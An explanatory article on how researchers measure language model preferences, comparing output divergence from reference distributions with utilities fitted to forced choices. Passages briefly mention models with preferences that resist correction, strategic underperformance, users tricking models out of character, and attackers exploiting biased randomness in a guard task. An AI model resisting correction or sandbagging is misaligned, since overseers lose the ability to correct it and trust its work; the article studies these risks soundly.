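# Measuring Language Model Preferences by Output Statistics and by Forced Choice

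## What a language model produces and what would count as a preference

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models prefer some tasks, topics, or states of the world to others. They use two kinds of method to try to find out. One compares what a model writes with a reference distribution, often the text the model learned from, to find where they differ. The other makes the model choose between options many times and ranks the options based on its choices. Both methods have to infer preferences from the probabilities the model assigns.

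### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

Models read and write in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The text so far is the context. For each context the network computes one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it with uᵢ for the logit of token i, a sum over every token j in the vocabulary, and τ for a setting called temperature:

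P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Software then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the context and runs the network again. Repeating this process produces both a chatbot's essay and its answer when someone asks it to pick option A or option B.

Suppose the context is "For lunch she had some" and the vocabulary has only three words, *soup*, *pasta* and *eels*, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the model writes *soup* 67% of the time, *pasta* 24% and *eels* 9%. At temperature 0.5 *soup* rises to 87% and *eels* falls below 2%. At temperature 2 *soup* drops to 51% and *eels* rises to 19%. Temperature changes how strongly the model favours the top word, but not the order of the three. As temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top token, and as it grows without limit, the model picks tokens at random with equal probability.

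A model that gives "soup" a high probability may only have read about many people who ate soup, so it would be odd to conclude that the model likes soup. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) uses the example of a biased coin. When a model completes a sentence that reports a toss, its probabilities estimate those of the source, so if the coin favours heads, the model is correct to give heads a higher probability.

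### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum threads. A base model has gone through only this stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress in *The Persona Selection Model* that a good predictor has to learn a lot about people. They gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what Linda wants, what David wants and what the story's author intends.

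A base model can already play a helpful assistant if the context sets up the part, for instance with a dozen or so sample conversations. In post-training, developers run the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the network to make replies they approve of more probable and replies they disapprove of less probable. The model's probabilities then reflect the developers' approval as well as what people would have written. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

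### A predictor with nothing left over

A base model that predicted its training text perfectly would continue a vegetarian's diary with the writer turning down steak, and a butcher's memoir with the writer praising it. Its output would be full of preferences, but they would all belong to people in the data, and the model would seem to have none of its own.

One proposal is to compare the model's output frequencies with the reference distribution and look for preferences where the two differ systematically. The rival proposal is to give the model options, record its choices, and test whether numbers assigned to the options (fitted utilities) can predict those choices, regardless of where the preferences came from.

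A *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", posted on the forum LessWrong, develops the intuition that a predictor has no preferences beyond prediction. It defines a system as goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that resist correction. Second, it must be incorrect to describe the system as having *unconditional* preferences about the outside world. Such a system's utility function concerns only the mapping from input to output, meaning which continuation to produce in a given context.

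One argument that training makes a model's preferences depend on context starts with a toy case. A single predictor is trained on the games of two players, one who plays chess and one who plays antichess, where the aim is to lose your pieces. If the antichess player's preferences influence its predictions in an ordinary chess game, it predicts the wrong move, and training weakens that influence. In an antichess game the same preferences lead to the right prediction, so training strengthens their influence there. Each player's preferences therefore come to affect predictions only in that player's game. As the training data grows to include more games and players, then all of human writing, computer programs and experimental logs, the number of preferences that could hold in every context shrinks towards zero.

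Someone could object that this is cheap, since a sufficiently long list of conditions describes any agent at all, including a ruthless one. The author agrees, and replies that the test runs the other way: the conditional description has to be the only kind that works. Several things would then violate goal agnosticism:

- A predictor trained to imitate one particular human in all situations. Humans have unconditional preferences about the world, and a perfect copy of the behaviour brings them along.
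- A predictor of all humans, if there is some preference that literally every human shares. The author counts this as a violation too, only a fairly welcome one.
- A predictor that chose its earlier words so as to make its later words easier to predict. It would be acting to bring about a result, where a plain predictor just predicts. The author expects ordinary pre-training to punish this, because the biased early word is itself a worse prediction.
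- Post-training that builds the helpful assistant in so firmly that its values no longer wait for a prompt to call them up. The author suspects that this has happened to a slight degree in chatbots like GPT-4, but notes that users can still trick such models out of character, so the values aren't truly unconditional.

The author has no proof that real systems are goal agnostic and says that evidence against it would be a large update.

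The imitator of a single human is a problem for the subtraction proposal. Its output matches its training text exactly, so its departure from that text is zero, yet it has every preference the human had. A model can also depart from its data without having a matching preference. Lowering the lunch model's temperature to 0.5 makes *soup* much more frequent than in the data, a large and systematic departure that nobody would call a liking for soup. A departure is at best a clue to a preference, and whether output departs at all depends on the reference distribution. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* cites a finding that models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, because heads is more common in the training text. That is a bias relative to a fair coin, but it may be no departure at all relative to the training text.

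### Preference relations and utility functions

The choice-based proposal borrows its definitions from economics. For a diner choosing among soup, pasta and eels, a preference relation records which dish in a pair the diner finds at least as good as the other. The relation is complete if, for every pair, the diner either ranks one dish above the other or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if the rankings are consistent across any three dishes, so that a diner who finds soup at least as good as pasta, and pasta at least as good as eels, also finds soup at least as good as eels.

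A diner who strictly prefers soup to pasta, pasta to eels and eels to soup has cyclic preferences, which no ranking can fit. A waiter could charge the diner a penny for each swap to a preferred dish. After three swaps, the diner would have the original dish again and three pennies less. Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster worry about it for models that spend money on someone's behalf.

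If a diner's preference relation over a finite menu is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it. The function assigns each dish a number, so that one dish's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the diner finds it at least as good. For a diner who prefers soup to pasta and pasta to eels, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because the relation fixes only the order. Giving the gaps a meaning takes more information, such as how often the diner wavers, and repeated sampling from a model provides similar information.

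Both conditions need care when the chooser is a language model. Buchanan and Foster translate completeness into menu adherence, meaning that all of the model's probability falls on the labels on offer, say "A" and "B". The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so a model can approach full menu adherence but never reach it. Menu adherence also differs from the diner's completeness, because a model can stick to the letters A and B without having a real view about the two options. A forced choice, which is a prompt that offers two options and accepts only one of them as an answer, imposes completeness. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the permitted answers, and many models chose them much of the time. Transitivity is the harder test because the prompt format doesn't guarantee it.

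Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. Logits correspond to utilities, and temperature sets the size of the noise. This identity holds for any softmax model, including the three-word lunch predictor, so it can't show that a preference is present. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the conditions of rational choice as something to test, not as a consequence of the architecture.

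### Kinds of choice

What the model has to do when it "chooses" varies a great deal from study to study.

The simplest design is the stated choice, in which a prompt names two things and the model reports which one it prefers. The answer has no consequences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this design to test five models on all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities.

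An experimenter can also place the choice in a story. The experimenter tells the model that it controls a trolley heading for five people and asks whether it will switch the track, rather than asking whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) draws its main distinction between the principles a model states in answer to general questions and the decisions it makes in concrete situations.

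In an enacted choice, the model has to carry out the option it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks, such as alphabetizing a shorter or a longer list of words. The model names its pick on the first line and then does the task. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same design, with the instruction "Pick one task to complete", but measures the choice by the probabilities of the letters A and B at the first token.

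In free output, the model isn't given a list of options to choose from. Wang and colleagues also told models that they had some free time and could write about anything or, in another version, do whatever they liked with a command line and a web browser.

In economics, "revealed preference" means preference inferred from what people do rather than what they report, but papers on language models use the term for different things. Wang and colleagues reserve it for enacted choices. *Alignment Revisited* and Mahajan and colleagues use it for decisions in described scenarios. Buchanan and Foster use it for a single token, "A" or "B", answering a question about two imaginary investment portfolios. Slama and colleagues use it for how often a model refuses to give donation advice about an entity it ranks low. Two papers that disagree about whether stated and revealed preferences match may therefore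 have measured different things.

Wang and colleagues object to the looser usage, arguing that a model could not plausibly take a hypothetical trolley problem to be a choice it really faces. That seems right, but the choices they test differ less from hypothetical ones than they seem to. The model names its pick before doing any of the work, so at that point the consequence is only a sentence in the prompt. Their handling of the longest tasks relies on this. They cut the output off at 300 tokens to save money, and argue that the cut is harmless because the model has no information about it when it chooses.

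### Three senses of preference

Researchers also mean different things by the word "preference" itself, and a model can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

In the least demanding sense, a preference is only a stable disposition to choose. A model that reliably picks crossword clues over unit conversion prefers crossword clues in this sense. Wang and colleagues adopt this sense because it lets them avoid the question of whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

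Others say a preference must be a motive, something that changes how hard the model works. The post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes experiments run with Yujun Zhou, notes that people show they value a thing by putting effort into getting it. The experimenters first fitted utilities to each model's paired choices. They then set up writing contests in which a winning entry would bring about a particular outcome. For example, if the model's essay on bike lanes won, a sponsor would fund a project that saves 60 giant pandas. Across four writing tasks, none of the seven models wrote reliably better for outcomes it had ranked high than for outcomes it had ranked low, although telling the models to try harder did improve their writing. So these models had preferences in the sense of a disposition, but the experiment found no sign of a motive. The difference matters for safety because, as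 Slama and colleagues point out, a model can't strategically underperform in pursuit of its own ends unless its preferences affect what it does.

The third sense is a trait that persists across contexts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that the preferences a model shows may belong to its persona and not to the model. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, its fitted utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the default Assistant (r = −0.146), so the two personas were disposed to choose differently. An ideal goal-agnostic predictor would be the extreme case, because its preferences would change with every prompt.

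Whether anything does survive in current assistants is an open question. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views. In one, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", after H. P. Lovecraft's monsters) that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the other, it works like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of their post, asks whether post-training gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. It also warns that assistants may become less persona-like with longer and more intensive post-training, which developers had already scaled up substantially during 2025.

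## Measuring how far a model's output departs from a reference distribution

A researcher comparing a model's output with a reference distribution has to turn both into frequencies over the same classes. For example, a researcher testing whether a model favours certain topics when it writes freely needs the frequency of each topic in both the model's output and the reference.

1. Choose a reference distribution. Here it is a collection of human blog posts, of which 50% deal with football, 30% with cooking and 20% with chess.
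2. Sample the model. The researcher sends the prompt "Write a short post about anything you like" 100 times, always in a new conversation and at the same temperature.
3. Classify the outputs by the same rules that sorted the human posts. Say that 20 posts deal with football, 30 with cooking and 50 with chess.
4. For each topic, divide the model's frequency by the reference frequency and take the natural logarithm. This is the log ratio.
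5. Average the log ratios, weighting each topic by how often the model wrote about it. This gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a single number for the whole departure.

With p for the model's frequencies and q for the reference frequencies, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

| Topic | Reference | Model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| Cooking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
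| Chess | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The sum is 0.2 × (−0.916) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.916, or about 0.27 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A log ratio of 0.916 means the model writes about chess two and a half times as often as the bloggers do. The divergence measures how quickly a reader could distinguish the two sources by topic alone. Each post by the model supplies 0.27 nats of evidence on average, so after ten posts the odds that the model wrote them, rather than the bloggers, are typically about 15 to 1.

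The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It doesn't show which outputs the model produces more often than the reference does, so identifying a preference also requires the log ratios. The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. If a fair coin is the reference and the model writes "heads" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats, but swapping the two gives 0.51. Some researchers prefer the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies and runs from 0 to 1. In the blog example it is 0.3, the share of posts that would have to change topic for the two distributions to match.

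Small samples slightly inflate the measured divergence. Even a model that matched the bloggers perfectly would show a divergence of about 0.01 nats in 100 posts by chance. If a topic never appears in the sample, its log ratio is minus infinity, and the researcher has to collect more posts or add a small count to every topic.

The choice of classes can distort the result far more. A classifier that groups football and chess as "games" finds 70% games and 30% cooking in both the bloggers' posts and the model's. The divergence falls to zero and no longer shows the model's apparent preference for chess.

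### Choosing the reference

The training corpus is difficult to use as a reference for finding what a model adds to its data. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the corpus, and even a published one gives misleading frequencies if a researcher uses all of it. A good predictor that receives "Write a short post about anything you like" should continue the way people continue after such a request, and few web pages begin with one. If people who answer such requests write about chess unusually often, the log ratio for chess will be positive because of the prompt, even if the model adds nothing to its data.

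Using a base model as the reference avoids this problem because it can take the same prompt as the assistant built from it. It also gives exact probabilities, so the researcher can sum the log ratios of a text's tokens without needing a classifier. But the comparison captures only the effects of post-training, because any leaning the network picked up in pre-training is present in both models and cancels out. The contexts also don't match perfectly, because the assistant's prompts are normally wrapped in chat markers, which a base model may process as an unusual kind of document.

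Human answers to the same question can serve as a reference that doesn't depend on any model, though it does depend on which people the researcher asks. A model's answers may differ from theirs because the model lacks information about their opinions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the use of models in place of survey respondents. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, each as 100 different people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from the real ones by an average total variation distance of 0.46. When they instead asked the model, in one call, to estimate how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22.

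Jang and colleagues also asked the model the same question 50 times with the same description of a person. In 57% of cases, the model gave the same answer every time. They treat this as a failure to draw from a distribution. But a real person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat the answer too, so the repetition alone is weak evidence. The mismatch between the pooled answers and the reference distribution is stronger evidence.

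Using a base model in place of human survey respondents would save money, but the evidence on whether it would work is indirect, because Jang and colleagues ran their survey test on GPT-4o, which is not a base model. In another test, they gave three base models and their post-trained versions five distributions, each stated in the prompt, and asked for one draw per call. The base models' outputs were about 0.2 from the target on average, compared with 0.34 for the post-trained version of Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen.

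That makes a base model the better stand-in of the two, but still a poor one. All three base models missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.3 or more, even though the test gave them the correct frequencies. On a survey question, a base model would also have to estimate the frequencies from its training data, which was not written by a random sample of the public. If an assistant's answers are 0.2 away from its base model's, post-training may have moved them closer to human opinion or further from it.

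A target stated in the prompt, such as "pick a number from 1 to 10 with equal probability", is the only reference whose frequencies the researcher knows exactly. But a departure from it may mean only that the model can't carry out the instruction.

### The average, the ideal and the sample

A model can also supply its own reference. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, borrowed the method from experiments on people. Psychologists had found that when people name the first number that comes to mind for, say, hours of television in a day, the number mixes what is usual with what is good. Sivaprasad and colleagues put three questions to a model, in separate conversations:

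- the average number of hours of TV a person watches in a day,
- the ideal number of hours for a person to watch,
- the number of hours a person watches, with neither adjective. This answer is the sample.

With A for the average, I for the ideal and S for the sample, they define the shift as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign term is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample falls on the ideal's side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal puts every concept on one scale, with 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α is 0.11 hours, or 7% of the way from the average to the ideal.

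The researchers tested 500 concepts from ten domains, asking GPT-4 each question ten times. Ten concepts failed and 46 had the same average and ideal. For 304 of the remaining 444 (68%), the sample fell on the ideal's side of the average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across 14 models the share ranged from 54% to 78%, and it was statistically significant for all but the smallest base model, Llama 2 7B. In all five Llama pairs the post-trained version leaned further towards the ideal than its base model, though the large Llama 3 base model was already at 73%. Post-training therefore can't be the only source of this tendency, and the project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

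Two further experiments test the idea on more than everyday quantities. In one, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of teachers, dogs, grandmothers and so on for how average, how ideal and how typical each was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the typicality rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating. For example, a grandmother who bakes superb cookies and gives wonderful advice was rated less average than one who is sometimes grumpy, but scored higher as an example of a grandmother. However, one of the three questions used to score typicality asked whether the description was a "good example", and the word "good" may have caused some of the shift toward the ideal.

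In the other, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times from lists of symptoms. The sample was shifted toward the ideal for 26 of 35 lists, and the ideal was usually a quicker recovery. A hospital that relied on such estimates might discharge patients too early. However, several of the shifts are so small that they could be rounding, such as from 12.5 weeks to 12.

### A pull towards the ideal or towards the number three

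An early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), covered far fewer concepts, which the revised paper keeps in an appendix. Its sample question was worded differently, asking the model for the first number that came to mind and telling it to be spontaneous. GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal's side for 24 of 36 concepts (one-sided p = 0.033).

GPT-4's samples are strange because they tend to be small numbers regardless of the concept. On average, it put daily calorie intake at 3.7, a night's sleep at 3.2 hours, and the amount a person cheats on taxes at $2.88. The mean sample was below 6 for 32 of the 36 concepts. At temperature zero, the model answered exactly 3 for 30 of 40 concepts.

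A simple way to test for a default number is to score an imaginary model that answers 3 to everything. Using GPT-4's own averages and ideals, this answer is on the same side of the average as the ideal for 26 of the 36 concepts, two more than GPT-4 managed. This is because most of the concepts are things people would like less of, such as lies, parking tickets and drunk driving. The ideal is below the average for 30 of the 36 concepts, and most of the averages are above 3, so any pull towards small numbers looks like a pull towards the ideal.

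The six concepts with an ideal above the average help distinguish a pull towards the ideal from a default answer near 3, because a pull towards the ideal should raise those samples. GPT-4's sample rose only for cups of coffee and loads of laundry, the two concepts whose averages are close enough to 2 that an answer near 3 counts as a rise. It fell for exercise, sleep, carbohydrates, and fruit and vegetables. The 36 concepts are therefore evidence of a default number and provide very little evidence about ideals. Sivaprasad and colleagues also use this list to compare the model's shifts with those of human subjects, and they find no correlation (−0.02). They conclude that the model's values differ from people's, but a model that keeps answering 3 would produce the same result.

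The experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is better because the experimenters controlled both the average and the ideal. They gave the model 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each. In one condition, doctors recommended glubbing and high numbers got the best grades. In another, doctors warned against it and low numbers got the best grades. In a neutral condition, the best grades went to numbers near the middle. The experimenters then asked the model to report the average or pick a sample number, with 100 runs of each.

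GPT-4 at temperature zero reported an average near 45 in every condition. Its samples averaged 46.6 when high numbers were best, 44.4 in the neutral condition and 36.0 when low numbers were best. Neither a default of 3 nor any other fixed number can produce those figures, since the samples changed with the grades. The samples also depended on the data. When the curve was centred on 545, they averaged 549 and 514 in the two graded conditions. Ten other made-up words gave similar results. Telling the model to avoid unusually low numbers didn't remove the downward shift.

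Mixtral's samples moved away from the ideal, rising to 46.9 from an average of 45.2 when low numbers had the best grades. Sivaprasad and colleagues list this among the significant results, but their test only checks whether samples and averages differ, regardless of direction. The downward shift in the other models may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt warns that more than a few minutes of glubbing a week is dangerous, and this advice from doctors may lead a model to pick a low number.

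The glubbing experiment answers the objection that every sample is a default number. It shows that an ideal written into the prompt can pull many models' samples, but this is weaker than the claim that models bring their own ideals to ordinary questions. The 500 concepts are the most important evidence for that stronger claim. Their sample question no longer asks for the first number that comes to mind, which may have stopped models from defaulting to three. But many of the concepts, such as bullying, littering and drunk driving, still have an ideal near zero. The right comparison for the 68% is the score of a constant answer, which could be well above half. It would also help to split the 444 concepts by whether the ideal is above or below the average, and check whether the shift appears in both groups.

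### Favoured numbers

The threes are part of a wider pattern. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they told the model not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Five other families of post-trained model each had a favourite number from 1 to 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

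Stating the probabilities in the prompt didn't help. Across seven targets, GPT-4o gave one option in over 94% of calls. When the target was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the reference frequencies in the blog example, its output frequencies were 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. The divergence from the target is a little under 0.6 nats, about twice that of the model that kept writing about chess.

One of their checks is evidence against a preference as the cause. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model always answered A, and when the percentages were swapped, it answered B. If it had simply preferred the letter A, it would have kept answering A after the swap. The model seems to have identified the likelier option from the instruction and given it every time.

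Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found a similar failure in Google's Gemini models and the open Qwen3 family, again with 7 and 42 among the favourites. Position bias explained some of the preferences. When asked to choose randomly from left, right, up, down and fire, the models leaned towards "up", but when "up" was moved to the front of the list, they leaned towards "left" and "right".

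Failing to choose uniformly has practical consequences. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker would get past a truly uniform guard 75% of the time, but one who had studied the models' habits would get through between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin point out more generally in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* that each sample from a model may be fine by itself while the collection is unsatisfactory.

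Base models stay closer to the reference distribution than post-trained models do. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities that two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, gave to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for a uniform draw. The base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave 69% to the digit 3. By the formula above, the divergence from uniform is about 0.04 nats for the base model and 1.3 nats for the post-trained one.

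Jang and colleagues tracked the change through the training of the earlier OLMo 2, whose intermediate versions are public. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preference data and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. More training doesn't always increase the distance. A Qwen model with a great deal of extra pre-training on code was at 0.17, slightly better than its own base model at 0.20. The distance can also grow without training on human ratings. Mistral's post-training consisted of imitating example answers, and its distance more than doubled. Some individual targets were exceptions to the overall pattern. For example, the post-trained Llama reproduced a 70/30 split almost exactly, while its base model didn't.

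### Other causes of departure

The simplest rival to a preference is learning error. A model may have the frequencies wrong because it saw too little text on a subject or fitted it badly. One check is to ask the model to describe the distribution. In Jang and colleagues' tests GPT-4o could write down the target frequencies to within 0.05 on every task, while its draws, under eight different prompts, averaged between 0.43 and 0.52 away. The model had the right numbers and failed to act on them, so ignorance can't be the explanation there. (The same gap complicates the work on ideals, since the "average" question asks for a description and the "sample" question for a draw.)

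Gu and colleagues report that strong models that can't produce randomness can still convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from the target distribution. Researchers can therefore supply a random number and check whether the departure disappears. If it does, the model was failing to randomise; otherwise, something else is causing the departure.

Decoding settings can also cause a departure, as temperature did for the lunch model, but they are easy to rule out because researchers can vary them or read the logits directly. Such checks show that the favoured numbers come from the network itself. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and various rules for discarding unlikely tokens, and the draws failed a test of fit every time. Raising the temperature to 10 mostly produced garbled answers. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the top two options sometimes differed by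 14 nats in log-probability. A 70/30 split would then need a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

A subtler cause is the taste of the people who rate answers during post-training. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, an article on work by Zhang and colleagues, human raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 6,874 pairs of answers, raters mostly chose the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability. A model trained on such ratings learns to favour what was already common, which would explain why chatbots keep telling the same joke. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers with a probability for each, and Jang and colleagues note that their own request for a description works the same way. Rater taste can't explain everything, since Mistral's draws got worse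 with no training on ratings, although the people who write example answers may also prefer the familiar.

Suppose that a bonus for familiarity squares each reference probability, after which the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The blog frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the log ratios are 0.27, −0.24 and −0.64. Football gains because it was already common. Halving the temperature of a model that chose its topic with a single token would do exactly the same thing. In general, for any exponent γ,

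ln( p(x) / q(x) ) = (γ − 1) · ln q(x) + constant

so the log ratios fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the reference frequency. This gives a test that needs nothing beyond the original data. If common classes gain and rare ones lose, along a line, then sharpening accounts for the departure, whether it came from the raters or from the temperature. Only a class that sits well off the line needs another explanation. In the original example the rarest topic gained the most, which sharpening can't produce.

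A researcher who suspected that model of preferring chess would need to run more checks. The log ratio should stay positive when the prompt is reworded, when any topics it lists are reordered, and when the reference changes from blog posts to the base model. Swapping the labels, as with the A and B targets, would show whether the output depends on chess itself or on whatever the prompt makes most prominent. The model should also write about chess more often than a simple constant habit would predict, a test the 36 concepts failed.

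A departure that passes all of these checks is a stable tendency in what the model writes, though it could still come from the persona or from a developer's instructions about suitable topics. It also doesn't show whether the model would choose chess over football if offered both. Wang and colleagues could test this for their 20 models because they had recorded the models' choices as well as their free essays.

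## Fitting utilities to forced choices

Researchers can convert the wins and losses from forced choices into numerical utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 chat models in *Utility Engineering*, and several later studies copy their method.

### Collecting the choices

The method starts from 500 short descriptions of things that could happen. Some are about the world, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or global poverty falling by 10%. Others are about "you", such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics.

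Each prompt presents two of these descriptions, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. The question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" follows, with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a stated choice, since neither outcome is brought about.

The experimenters present each pair to the model in both orders, because many models favour one of the two answer letters. They usually ask each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and record how often the model picks each option. If it picks a horse over a kayak in 17 of the 20 answers, the horse's frequency is 0.85.

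With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take almost 2.5 million answers per model. Many of those answers would also be wasted. Nearly any model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so the answer says little about where either one belongs in the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose the pairs as they go, much as a chess tournament matches players with similar ratings:

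1. Compare each outcome with the same small number of randomly chosen others, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. For every pair not yet asked, work out the gap between the two fitted utilities and how many comparisons the two outcomes have already had.
3. Pick new pairs that have both a small gap and few earlier comparisons. If there are too few of these, loosen the limits, then add random pairs.
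4. Ask the model about the new pairs, fit again, and return to step 2.

This gave more accurate utilities than asking the same number of questions about randomly chosen pairs. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the fit's confident predictions and refits the utilities. This step adds no new evidence about the language model.

### From choices to utilities

The fit uses a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory an outcome doesn't have one fixed utility. Each time the question comes up, the chooser draws a utility for each option from that option's own bell curve and picks the option with the higher draw. The bell curve for outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the draws for different outcomes are independent. The probability of choosing x over y is then

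P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the horse has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the two draws has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the model picks the horse with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. If both variances were 2, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or 0.69.

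A computer adjusts all the means and variances together until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded frequencies. Any single frequency is easy to match, but the horse's mean and variance must also fit the results when it is paired with a cash prize, a new job and a carbon tax. If the model's choices contradict one another, no set of means and variances will fit them well.

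Wang and colleagues used the other common choice, the Bradley–Terry model, for their enacted choices between tasks. It gives each option a single score θ:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y))))

This is the softmax with two options and a temperature of 1. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 1.67 gives 0.84, the probability for the horse and the kayak.

The two models differ in the shape of the noise. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution, whereas *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by assuming logistic noise with a scale of one. When two options are far apart, the less preferred one wins more often under Bradley–Terry than under Thurstone's model. Suppose both models agree on how often the horse beats the kayak, and a third outcome lies three times as far below the horse as the kayak does. The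 third outcome would beat the horse about once in 740 answers under Thurstone's model and about once in 150 under Bradley–Terry. Twenty answers per pair are too few to tell the models apart.

The separate variances matter more. Suppose a model's answers about owning a popular domain name are so erratic that the domain name wins about half the time against almost anything. A Thurstone fit can represent this with a very wide bell curve. Bradley–Terry assigns each outcome only a score, so it would put the domain name somewhere in the middle and wrongly predict that the domain name nearly always beats the asteroid.

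Adding 5 to every mean changes no prediction in either formula, because both use only the gaps between means. In Thurstone's model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation also changes no prediction. The method therefore ranks the descriptions and measures the gaps between them relative to the noise in the answers, but it doesn't provide a zero point. The asteroid may come far below the kayak, but we can't tell from the numbers whether the model rates the kayak as good or only as less bad. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) sets the outcome "no change" to zero to compare several fits. Other researchers get a zero point by offering the model an opt-out.

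### Testing the fit

A Thurstone fit has two adjustable numbers per outcome, so it could match chance patterns in the data. To check this, researchers hold back some of the pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and predict which option the model chose more often in each held-back pair. The share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

Mazeika and colleagues found higher accuracy in larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models with four kinds of outcome: policies, and saved lives classified by religion, by nationality and by animal species. Accuracy averaged 94.4% across the 28 fits, and the lowest was 88.9%. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI might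 teach. The fitted utilities agreed with 92.8% of the model's choices.

These figures depend on which pairs the researchers ask about. Autenrieth wrote the descriptions in threes, one following a teaching principle, one neutral and one violating it. Many pairs therefore compare good teaching with bad, which makes them easy to predict. Close pairs lower the accuracy even for a perfectly coherent chooser. If a model's true probability of picking the horse is 0.6, about one in six sets of ten answers will have a majority for the kayak, and the test will count a correct utility as an error. Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, so a prediction of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

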